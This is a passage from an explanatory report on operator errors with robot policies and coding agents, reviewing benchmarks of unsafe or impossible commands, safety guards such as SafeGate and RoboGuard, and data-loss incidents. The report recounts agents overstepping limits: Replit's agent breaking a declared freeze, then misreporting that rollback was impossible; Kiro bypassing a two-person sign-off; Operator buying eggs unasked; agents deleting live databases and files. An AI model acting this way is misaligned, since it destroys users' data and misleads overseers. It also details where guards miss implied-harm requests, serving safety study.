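None of the three resulting policies completed a task in 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", and in at least 98 per cent of those episodes the arm touched nothing. Their success on real instructions remained between 91.5 and 95.0 per cent. The arm still drifted, and a few centimetres of drift matters more beside someone's hand than above an empty counter. When no task was given, one policy stayed within 5 cm in 87.5 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the input, but the other two did so in 1.0 to 57.0 per cent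 and 25.0 to 81.0 per cent.

The policies did worse when the researchers asked for objects that were not in the kitchen. All three started every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about as often as the policy without the extra training. They had learned to recognise an input that contains no task, but not to tell whether a task can be done.

### Why blocking empty commands is not enough

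Instead of using any of the three remedies, an engineer could install an interlock that blocks movement whenever no command is present. This needs no training or threshold. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from the episodes they had already run. For π0.5, it would have prevented all 188 unrequested completions that followed an empty instruction, but none of the 180 that followed "do something" or the 173 that followed "xxx".

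This interlock helps when a connection drops or a speech recogniser fails, but it does not prevent most of the errors that concern a designer here, because an operator who presses the wrong button still sends a command. Whoever issues the command must still make sure that it is intended, possible and suitable, and a person who has pressed the wrong button believes that it is. The interlock also acts only once, when the command arrives, although the movement may last for minutes.

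The command may itself come from a model. Many robots use a vision-language model as a planner, which turns a request and an image into steps for the robot to carry out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether six such models would decline a bad request or ask about it. They paired 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions in eight categories, including missing objects, ambiguous references, physical impossibilities, contradictions and false assumptions, such as a request to turn off a monitor that is already off.

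The planners declined between 9.2 and 39.0 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, declined 16.5 per cent. The planners did best when an object was missing, declining 41.3 per cent of those requests on average, and worst when several objects fitted the description, declining 2.6 per cent. GPT 5.4's most common failure was to pick one of the matching objects without asking. Giving the GPT 5.4 models more time to reason made them decline less often, perhaps because they used the extra time to find workarounds.

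Unlike the VLA policies, the planners responded strongly to a written rule. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, a prompt that presented declining as a valid answer raised the rate of declining from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.3 per cent for GPT 5.4 Mini. A planner can decline because it answers in words, while the VLA policies in these tests can only produce movements.

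The improvement is hard to judge because the benchmark contains only instructions that a planner should decline, so a planner that declined everything would score 100 per cent. The scores don't show how many good commands the new prompt would block. Yeke and colleagues also used still images and did not test a conversation in which the operator could answer the planner's question.

### When the task is impossible

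Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, examined impossible commands in more detail than Jang and colleagues, with eight VLA policies. They altered valid LIBERO instructions to create 1,413 conflicts of four kinds:

- The instruction contradicts itself.
- It names an object that isn't in the scene.
- It assumes a false spatial relation, such as a bowl being to the left of a plate when it is to the right.
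- It asks for something physically infeasible.

The researchers tested each conflict with and without an added prompt to check the instruction's assumptions, for a total of 2,826 test tasks. They ran each task from five starting states and compared every run with a run of the same policy on the valid instruction from the same starting state.

With valid instructions, the policies completed 78.7 to 99.0 per cent of the tasks. When the instruction contained a conflict, they still completed the original task in 22.5 to 77.2 per cent of runs. π0.5 had the highest rate, only 17.3 percentage points below its rate with valid instructions. Contradictions and missing objects disrupted the policies least. LIBERO often pairs one layout with one task, so part of this persistence probably has the same cause as the results of Jiang and colleagues, with the scene prompting the familiar task regardless of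 the instruction.

A policy can have a low completion rate and still keep the robot moving. Hou and colleagues examined runs where a policy failed under the conflict but had succeeded with the valid instruction. On average, the gripper still moved 59 to 74 per cent as far towards the original object as it had in the valid run. The size of its movements fell by only 13 to 37 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a robot that had stopped. The researchers call this "Failed Persistence". Such a failure does little to protect someone standing beside the robot, since the arm still sweeps through the same space.

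Prompting the policies to check the instruction's assumptions helped no more than the added sentence had in the kitchen experiment. None of the eight policies improved on all four measures of movement. One policy, π0-FAST, completed 20.8 percentage points fewer tasks with conflicting instructions, but it also completed 38.8 points fewer with valid ones, because the prompt had made it worse at the tasks in general.

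Results were similar in another 2026 benchmark, *STAGE*, where policies without an outside check carried out 92.7 per cent of invalid instructions written from templates. The ability to reject or defer such commands has to be added, and researchers have started to build systems that have it.

### When the task is possible but unsuitable

A robot that recognises impossible requests could still hand a knife to a baby, because that request is possible. SayCan's feasibility scores have the same limitation. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how policies handle dangerous but feasible requests, using pairs of tasks that require almost the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. In another, it places a power bank on either a tray or a stovetop. If a policy does the safe task but not the unsafe one, lack of skill is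 unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers trained four policies on demonstrations of the safe tasks only and tested them on ten pairs. As a policy got better at the safe tasks during training, it also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, the policy π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones. In 61 per cent of the unsafe runs, it reached a position from which the harmful result was imminent. Many of the runs that ended without harm therefore did so because the policy fumbled, and one with a better grip would have completed the unsafe task.

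In a further test on a physical arm, π0 attempted each instruction 100 times, with harmless substitutes for the real hazards. It completed 46.0 per cent of safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of unsafe ones. For handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89 and 82 per cent respectively.

After the researchers added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm approached and then withdrew, the share of unsafe tasks that π0 completed on the physical arm fell to 0.4 per cent, while its performance on the safe ones hardly changed. This is good evidence that the lack of such examples is a main cause of the problem, but weaker evidence of a general ability to refuse, because the demonstrations came from the same kinds of scenario as the test. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked and sounded alike, including the pair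 involving the baby.

Sometimes the only sign that a task is unsuitable is the reason the speaker gives for it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to five ordinary tasks in the LIBERO kitchen. A request to turn on the stove, for example, might come with the remark that the cat likes to settle on it and needs to learn not to. They wrote three versions of each reason, one implying the harm, one stating it as a fact and one announcing it as the goal, plus a harmless version for comparison.

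π0.5 completed the task in 97.1 per cent of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4 to 96.6 per cent with a harmful one. A second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached. That looks like caution, but it failed just as completely when the reason was harmless, because its training had included only the bare instructions and it couldn't cope with an extra sentence.

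The study is about malicious commands, but its result also applies to careless ones. An operator might mention that the cat is asleep on the stove and ask the robot to turn the stove on, without connecting the two. π0.5 would comply, whereas a colleague would object.

Karne and Balaji also tested three text guards, models that read a request and flag it if it seems harmful. At thresholds suited to chat, the guards flagged 92 to 98 per cent of requests that stated the harm but at most 6 per cent of those that implied it. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82 per cent of the requests that implied harm.

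This comparison makes the guards look worse than they are, because the people also saw harmful intent in 10 per cent of the harmless requests. When the researchers lowered the thresholds until the guards flagged about a tenth of ordinary robot instructions, the share of implied-harm runs that π0.5 completed without a flag fell to 13 per cent for the best guard, WildGuard. That is close to human performance, although the researchers set the thresholds using only 71 ordinary instructions. The other guards still missed between a third and two-thirds of such runs.

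Robot training may remove some of the information that a check could use. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal activations. They scored each classifier by its chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score for implied harm was almost perfect with the vision-language model underlying π0.5, and 0.20 lower with π0.5 itself. The classifiers may have relied partly on vocabulary, since one given only the list of words in each request scored 0.97.

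None of these experiments quite reproduces an appropriate command given in the wrong place. Karne and Balaji kept the scene fixed and changed the reason, while Chen and colleagues changed both the objects and the wording of the command. In a restaurant, the command to dance is the same whether or not the floor is clear. To test for that error, an experimenter would have to give a robot the same command in an empty room and with a table within reach, then compare what it does.

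## What can be built around a robot policy to catch a bad command?

If a policy moves the robot whatever the command, the system needs another way to catch a bad one. Researchers have added a gate outside the policy that checks the command before the robot moves, and have trained policies on commands the robot should refuse. Unlike the gate that Jang and colleagues tested, the systems below try to judge the command itself.

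### One command through SafeGate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which is for robots that use a language model as a planner. Its hazard categories are adapted from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, but using SafeGate does not make a robot comply with that standard.

One test command was "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". It doesn't say what is in the bottle, and SafeGate deferred. Apart from that outcome, the details below are an illustration of how SafeGate's six stages work.

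The first stage looks for hazards. A language model receives the command, a written description of the scene, any known facts about the person the robot is serving, and a statement of what the robot can do. It works through three levels, adding information each time:

- **Task.** The model considers only the command. Bottles can break or leak.
- **Place.** It adds the scene, which might include a step at the bedroom door.
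- **User.** It adds the person, who might be a child.

At each level, the model checks for physical injury, psychological distress, work beyond the robot's safe limits, and dangers that remain after the task. It rates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot could prevent it. It also lists unknowns and is instructed to flag missing facts about the user instead of assuming they are harmless. Here the contents of the bottle are a critical unknown.

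The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for breakable objects might require a firm grip and a low speed. A hazard that fits no template stays unmatched.

The third stage is a fixed rule that involves no language model. It goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. Reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented.
2. Defer if nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
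3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is unknown.
5. Defer if the model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a hazard of the highest severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

The command to hand over the bottle reaches the fourth line, so the robot asks what the bottle contains. If the operator says it is a sealed plastic bottle of water for an adult, the analysis runs again and the command can pass. If it contains drain cleaner and the person is a toddler, the gate should reject the command.

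The fourth stage combines the matching templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. An invariant, such as "the bottle stays sealed", must hold throughout. A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the robot might have to confirm that the person is awake before handing over the bottle. The robot stops if an abort condition becomes true, for example if it gets too close to a child.

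In the fifth stage, a planner writes the steps, and a program works through them before the robot acts, tracking where the robot is, what it holds, which doors are open and how far away people are. A plan that opened the bottle in the kitchen would violate the invariant. If the planner can't fix the plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. The sixth stage checks the same conditions while the robot works, and any violation halts the robot permanently, which the planner can't override.

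SafeGate has some weak points. The rule in the third stage is predictable, but it authorises commands by default and relies on a language model to identify the hazards. If the model overlooks a hazard, the contract won't contain a condition for it, so the later stages are unlikely to catch it. When a hazard has no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one. A hurried user could write a weak template that affects every later command, which would be another case of a setting left on from earlier.

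The monitor also checks its conditions only before and after each action. That may be often enough for a robot that picks up a bottle and puts it down, but not for a two-minute dance that counts as one action. Because SafeGate intercepts every command in ordinary language, a designer would have to exempt "stop".

### How good are SafeGate's results?

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, each with a written description of the scene. They compared SafeGate with two earlier safeguards and with two language models given only a prompt to authorise, defer or reject. One safeguard, SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is a planner that keeps a robot's plan within constraints the user has specified. The other, RoboGuard, checks plans against rules a designer has written in advance, and is presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran,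 Robey and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate and the two plain language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, all stopped every unsafe command, but SafeGate interfered with fewer safe ones. It blocked 6 of 83, while GPT-4o deferred on 40 (48.2 per cent) and Gemini blocked 73. In the earlier restaurant dance example, a check stopped being worthwhile once it blocked more than about 22 per cent of good commands. SafeGate's rate here would be well below that limit and GPT-4o's well above it, although GPT-4o deferred by asking a question, which is usually less disruptive than a refusal.

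SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, where the benchmark's correct answer is to ask for more information. It asked on 13 of 46, while GPT-4o asked on 42. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate authorised the commands it could resolve by reasoning, which the benchmark still counts as wrong. They don't report how many of the other 33 it authorised and how many it rejected. SafeGate asked about the bottle, but these figures suggest it often wouldn't ask about a similar command.

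The perfect score on unsafe commands also needs some caution. The gate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, but even if these were a random sample of those a robot might meet, the true miss rate could statistically be as high as about 3 per cent. The commands were not a random sample, and the test may favour the kinds of hazard Obi and colleagues already had in mind, because they built the benchmark as well as the gate and wrote the first version of the hazard library.

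The scene was also supplied as text. If the text mentions a child beside the robot, the hardest part of the job, noticing the child, is already done. A real robot would depend on cameras and software for this, and they can miss the child.

Both language models in the comparison are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might need less of SafeGate's structure to tell safe commands from unsafe ones. But newer models don't reliably reject bad commands without guidance. The planners that Yeke and colleagues tested accepted most bad instructions until the prompt listed declining as a valid answer.

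In a further test with 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios in which the danger came from missing information. Because every scenario was hazardous, a gate that blocked everything would also have scored 30 out of 30.

### Why RoboGuard did so much worse than in its own tests

RoboGuard accepted 39 per cent of the unsafe commands in SafeGate's benchmark. In its own simulated tests, however, it cut the success rate of the strongest prepared attacks from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent and let every safe task through. Much of the difference comes from what each test required it to do.

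RoboGuard starts from general rules such as "do not harm humans". While the robot works, a language model applies each rule to the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and people. If the map shows a person in a corridor, the model might produce the condition "never go to that part of the corridor". The conditions are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, so an ordinary program can check the robot's plan against them. If the plan breaks a condition, the program replaces the plan with one that complies.

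The model that writes the conditions never receives the operator's command. Ravichandran and colleagues isolated the model to protect it from requests worded to trick the robot, but this also helps with honest mistakes. An operator who wrongly says that the corridor is empty can't make the guard drop a condition based on the map.

RoboGuard's tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. Three rules, about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, covered most of these. SafeGate's benchmark included dangers that come from missing information or appear only after the task is finished, which none of RoboGuard's rules addressed. SafeGate also tested RoboGuard on commands and scene descriptions, whereas RoboGuard is designed to check plans against a map that changes as the robot moves.

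The comparison is unfair to SELP for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues designed it to follow complex requests accurately. SELP translates a request into several logical formulas, keeps the version most of them agree on, and restricts the plan to steps that satisfy it. If the request is a mistake, SELP will carry it out more reliably.

Even the attacks in RoboGuard's own tests are a poor guide to operator error. The unguarded planner complied with plainly worded requests for harmful behaviour only 1.3 per cent of the time, because they sounded harmful. An operator's mistaken command can sound harmless, such as "Do the dance" when the robot is beside a laid table.

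### Training the robot to refuse

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA policy to answer in words when a command refers to something that isn't there. Its training data included two kinds of false command. Some named a plausible but absent object, such as a safe when the scene contained only a jar, and the policy learned to reply that it couldn't see a safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. Others were nonsense, such as "open the top elephant", and the policy learned to say so and stop.

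The researchers tested it on nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes for each. The policy recognised every command that named a plausible but absent object. It recognised 95.6 per cent of nonsense commands, based on the average of the paper's task-by-task results. The paper gives 97.78 per cent for nonsense commands, but that figure is the average over both kinds. The same design without this training recognised none.

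Success on valid commands was 42.67 per cent with the training and 38.67 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Success fell on three of the nine tasks, including putting money in a safe, where it dropped from 40 to 28 per cent. The results don't show whether the robot failed on valid commands because it carried them out badly or wrongly refused them, so the rate of false stops is unknown.

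A high refusal score can mislead. In one task, the policy rejected every false command about closing a jar, but it also never closed the jar on a valid command. Hou and colleagues argue that evidence of refusal requires a robot that can do the valid task and that suppresses the movement when the command is bad, so by their standard the jar result is weak evidence.

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a language model that looks at the scene and a smaller policy that moves the arm. The language model outputs either an "act" signal, which carries information about the movement, or a "reject" signal, which stops the arm. It learned when to reject from 14,253 faulty instructions of six kinds: the wrong colour or texture, the wrong shape or size, an absent object, an impossible motion, a safety risk, and irrelevance.

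In the main simulated test, the robot received one faulty instruction and then five valid ones in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed all five in 20.7 per cent of runs. When a separate model, GPT-4o, judged each instruction before the same kind of movement policy acted on it, the figure was 6.2 per cent.

The score counts only what the robot completes after the faulty instruction, so it is weaker evidence for putting refusal inside the policy than it appears. Song and colleagues also report results without a faulty instruction, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

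| System | First valid task completed, no faulty instruction | First valid task completed after a faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| The same policy behind GPT-4o | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The faulty instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by 6.6 percentage points and the GPT-4o gate's by only 0.9. (The gate's 65.2 per cent is the policy's own score, so it is accurate for the gate only if GPT-4o would not have blocked any good instructions.) RationalVLA's lead therefore seems to come mainly from understanding unfamiliar wording. The separate gate protected against a bad command at least as well in this test.

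The results on a real robot arm are less clear. RationalVLA completed 80.0 per cent of two-part tasks that began with a faulty instruction, compared with 8.3 per cent for the GPT-4o gate. But most of that gap was also present on single valid instructions, where the figures were 85.0 and 16.7 per cent.

### Abstaining when a movement looks dangerous

A guard can also judge the proposed movement rather than the wording of the command. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) builds on policies that propose several movements and carry out the one that scores best. These policies pick a movement even when all the proposals are bad, so *BOKBO* adds the option of doing nothing.

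A small model looks at the camera images and the chosen movement and predicts whether the robot will press too hard on something. The robot abstains if this risk score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use recorded decisions for which they know the outcome. If there are *n* of these and the aim is a violation rate of at most *ε*, they choose the threshold so that

(violations it would have let through) / *n* ≤ *ε* − 1/(*n* + 1).

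With 375 recorded decisions and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold may let through at most 17 violations. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. It assumes little about how the model works, but it assumes that future cases resemble the recorded ones.

In simulation, violations fell from 8.6 per cent to 3.1 per cent of executed movements, and the robot still acted on 80 per cent of decisions. The 5 per cent limit held in 86 per cent of repeated trials with different divisions of the data. Part of the shortfall may come from the formula, which divides by all the recorded decisions, including those where the robot would have abstained. If the robot acts on 300 of the 375 recorded decisions, 17 violations are 5.7 per cent of its movements, which is over the limit.

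Singh and colleagues also found that the policy's own confidence score was nearly useless as a warning. When they created alternative movements by adding random noise, the score tracked the amount of noise almost perfectly but had almost no relation to the violations. The score was somewhat more informative when the alternatives came from the policy's own randomness, but their separate model still did better.

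BOKBO addresses only the danger of excessive force. It defines a violation as using much more force than a person needed for the same task, so the limit varies by object. For butter, the limit was 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kilograms, because the recorded demonstrations also showed very high forces. Such a limit is based on normal handling and does not measure what a hand could withstand. A robot that gently delivered the wrong bottle would also pass.

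The guard also has to be refitted for each robot policy. When the researchers trained the risk model on one policy and used it with another, the limit held in only 42 per cent of trials.

### Choosing between acting and asking

The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) judges both the command and what the robot can do. It draws ten possible movements from the policy, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and describes the results in words. A language model then answers a multiple-choice question about what the user wanted, with the descriptions and "none of these" as the options.

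The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It sets the threshold from 80 earlier cases so that it should keep the right options at least 85 per cent of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the user says "put the cup in a bin" when there are two bins. If the model gives the left bin a probability of 0.45, the right bin 0.40 and "none" 0.15, the system keeps both bins and the robot asks which one to use. If the system keeps only one bin, the robot acts. If it keeps only "none", the robot asks a person to take over and correct the movement.

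The researchers compared this on a real robot arm with an earlier version that always used the language model's first choice. With 20 ambiguous instructions about the cup, the robot did the wrong thing in 10 per cent of trials, down from 40 per cent with the earlier version. With 20 clear instructions, the rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent.

After the robot was trained on the corrections people had made, its success on ambiguous instructions rose from 65 to 80 per cent, but its wrong actions also rose, from 10 to 20 per cent. It had stopped asking for help in cases where it used to, and some of its new attempts failed. Errors rose only from two to four in 20 trials, which may be chance, but a designer should still measure errors separately from successes after any such training.

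The system asks the operator a multiple-choice question only when a command has several plausible meanings. If the operator names the wrong bin by mistake, the command is still clear, so only one option remains and the robot acts on it. The guarantee also assumes that the simulator predicts the results correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. If the simulator leaves out a glass in the arm's path, the question won't mention it either.

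### Do these guards fail together with the policy?

| Guard | What it needs to know | What it misses | Does it fail independently of the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | An accurate description of the scene and user, and a library of hazards | Hazards the language model doesn't list, and changes during an action | Partly, but a missing fact can mislead the gate and the planner alike |
| RoboGuard | The designer's rules and an accurate map | Dangers that no rule covers | Partly, but it uses the same map as the planner |
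| Hsieh and colleagues' policy | Examples of impossible commands | Possible commands that are unsuitable | No, one network does both jobs |
| RationalVLA | Examples of faulty instructions | Faults unlike its examples | Mostly no, because the model that rejects also directs the movement |
| BOKBO | Records of the policy's own violations | Harm that doesn't involve excessive force | Partly, since it has a separate model but uses the same cameras |
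| Yuan and colleagues' system | Similar past commands and a reliable simulator | Clear commands that are wrong | Partly, since a separate model judges the policy's predicted results |

None of the guards is fully independent. Even RoboGuard, whose language model does not receive the operator's words, used GPT-4o to write both the plans and the safety conditions. Some of its failures came from not identifying a hammer as a possible weapon, and a planner running on the same model may well make the same mistake.

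A more basic problem with the learned methods is that if a policy fails to detect a child, the part of it that should reject the command probably won't detect the child either. In that case, a simple range sensor that slows the arms would add more protection than a second language model, although it couldn't distinguish water from drain cleaner.

A designer could use both a language-based gate to check what the command means and a sensor to measure the distance to people. The gate would defer on the bottle, and the sensor would stop a dance that the gate had wrongly authorised. None of these studies measures how well the combination works.

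### Tests near people

The RoboGuard evaluation came closest to testing a real robot with people nearby. Ravichandran and colleagues installed RoboGuard on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and tried to make the robot carry out 35 harmful tasks. All the prepared attacks worked without the guard, but none worked with it, and the guarded robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

In one trial, the command was to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard created a condition that kept the robot away from them. This is evidence that a guard can respond to a person who wasn't on the map when the command arrived. But the command was a deliberate attack rather than an operator's mistake, and the robot was a slow-moving vehicle without arms.

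Obi and colleagues also ran SafeGate on a real robot, including the contract and the monitoring that the written benchmark left out. They report that these worked but give no success rates. RationalVLA and Yuan and colleagues' system were tested on real arms with objects on a table, and the other two methods ran only in simulation.

None of these studies reports a trial in which an operator made an honest mistake while people stood within the robot's reach. It is therefore unknown whether any of these guards would have prevented the dance in Cupertino or the kick in Xiangyang.

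## What is the wrong button for a software agent?

A coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on someone's behalf, takes most of its commands as typed sentences, so its operator has no separate "wave" and "kick" buttons to confuse. The usual equivalent of pressing the wrong button is making a reasonable request while the agent has the wrong permissions or is connected to the wrong system. In some recent cases of data loss, the operator's request was sound, but the agent chose the wrong target.

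### What a setting does to a sentence

Two kinds of settings determine what an agent does with a request. One limits how much the agent may do before asking permission, and the other limits which files, databases and accounts its commands can reach.

In late 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, listed four main permission modes. In plan mode, the agent read files and proposed changes but made none. In the default mode, it asked before using a tool that could change something. A third mode let it edit files without asking, and a fourth skipped all permission prompts. OpenAI's documentation for its agent Codex instead described two separate settings. An approval policy governed when the agent had to ask, and a sandbox setting restricted its commands to reading, allowed writing only inside the project folder, or imposed no limits.

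Suppose an operator types "delete the duplicate customer records".

| Permission setting | Agent connected to a test database | Agent connected to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Describes the deletion | Describes the deletion |
| Ask before each action | Waits for approval, then deletes invented customers | Waits for approval, then deletes real customers |
| Act without asking | Deletes invented customers | Deletes real customers |

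If the agent misjudges which records are duplicates, the mistake is a nuisance in the middle column but may be a disaster in the last column.

Claude Code displayed the permission mode at the bottom of the terminal, and the operator changed it by pressing shift and tab together, which stepped from asking, to editing without asking, to planning. An operator who wanted plan mode but pressed one time too few therefore left the agent free to edit. The latching pedal in Sellen and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, because the mode stays on after the operator's attention has moved elsewhere. The switch that skips all the prompts has the word "dangerously" in its name, and it "does exactly what it says", according to a commenter on *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a forum thread that tamnd started.

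The database connection is harder to see. A developer might open a terminal in the morning to investigate a fault in the live system, and the window may still hold the live database's address after lunch. If she then asks the agent to "reset the database and load the sample data", an instruction that is routine on a test system will destroy the live database. The screen may look the same in both cases, so the design fails the test that Andre and Degani applied to cruise control.

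Fortune (2026) reports a similar case in which an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website when it began to destroy the live version, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev had earlier made a small mistake while setting up a new laptop, and the wrong setting caused the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete.

A stored password or inherited permission can have the same effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro received a bug to fix in December 2025, along with an engineer's elevated access. That access let it bypass the two-person sign-off that Amazon normally required. It deleted an environment in order to recreate it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said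 the AI was not the cause. But the misconfigured role made an ordinary request to fix a bug dangerous. The agent that deleted the database of the company PocketOS likewise used a token that was issued for managing domain names but also allowed deletion.

Agents that operate a web browser also have modes, although nobody may have labelled them. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The agent had switched modes, from searching to buying, without being told to.

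Makers can give an agent access to a live system without letting it damage that system. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) announces tools from the database company Supabase that let coding agents run scheduled checks for errors in live projects. One tool searches a project's logs and has read-only access, so a badly worded request may return the wrong answer but can't erase the logs.

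### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze". According to SaaStr's site, the loss was 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin's command was right. His error, if he made one, was to treat the freeze as a mode of the machine when it existed only as words in the conversation. In Weng and colleagues' terms it was a prompt-only condition. He worked this out himself two days later. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report, quotes his complaint that apps of this kind offer "no way to enforce a code freeze". Seconds after he posted this, he added, the agent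 broke the freeze again. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI.)

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the design, saying that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases and was working on a planning-only mode. Separation is the stronger fix because it doesn't depend on the operator choosing a mode or the agent obeying one.

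It is less clear what the agent got wrong. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at some empty query results. But a model's explanation after the event is only more generated text, and this agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, when in fact the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. His remark that he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS" is also ambiguous. In The Register's report, it follows a description of a database of fictional people that the agent had invented, so he may have meant that and not the deletion.

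**A live database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026.** A developer asked Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to work on a personal website. The developer connected it directly to the site's live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), which retells the developer's Reddit post.

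The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database. To compare two versions of a database's structure, Prisma may need a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before replaying the project's recorded changes from the beginning. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database, deleting all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. It then began to rebuild the structure from outdated records that had never included two of the tables.

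The developer made a real error in granting too much access. But no account shows that he told the agent the live database was disposable, and that mistake was the agent's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the reset to 28 July and adds that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. It also preserves the start of his post, in which he says he had decided to try Claude Code and lost the database within ten minutes.

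Either of two barriers would probably have prevented the loss. With a separate test database that had its own password, the agent would not have had the live database's address to supply. Alternatively, Prisma could have blocked the emptying of a shadow database that already held users' data, the same kind of context check that a dancing robot needs before it swings its arms.

In September 2026, a script written by Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds on a Windows developer's computer. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) recounts the incident from the developer's own analysis. He had asked the agent to refresh a second copy of his project, used for testing. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so it wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are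 links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed these links into the live project and deleted what it found there.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as live. The deletions also damaged the project's local history, and he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the developer has since deleted his Reddit post, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

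Here the operator's command was correct. The missing backup made the loss worse but did not cause the deletions, and the agent reported the damage only after the script had finished. The missing barrier was a check, before each deletion, that followed the path to the file's true location and stopped the script if that was outside the mirror. Antipov mentions Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach but does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer. Even with a sandbox, the developer would have needed to restrict it to the mirror, because a boundary around the whole project would have allowed the deletions.

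| Case | What the operator did | What the agent got wrong | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Ordered a freeze that the software could not enforce | Changed the live system despite the freeze | Separate test and live databases |
| Live database reset, July 2026 | Gave the agent full access to live data | Supplied the live database as a disposable one | A limited password, or a check before emptying |
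| Deleted project, September 2026 | Asked for a routine refresh, with no current remote backup | Treated links to live files as part of the old copy | A check of each file's true location |

### Can an agent commit a mode error?

The July 2026 case closely fits the definition of a mode error, except that the agent, rather than a person, misjudged the mode. A competent engineer would empty a scratch database and replay the changes, and the command was wrong only because the database was live.

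The term applies whenever an agent sends commands that suit one state of the system while the system is in another. Some may object that an agent has no beliefs, so this is just an ordinary bug, but the term doesn't depend on whether the agent has beliefs. It is useful because it suggests the same remedies as for people, which are to make the two states look different or to make the command harmless in both.

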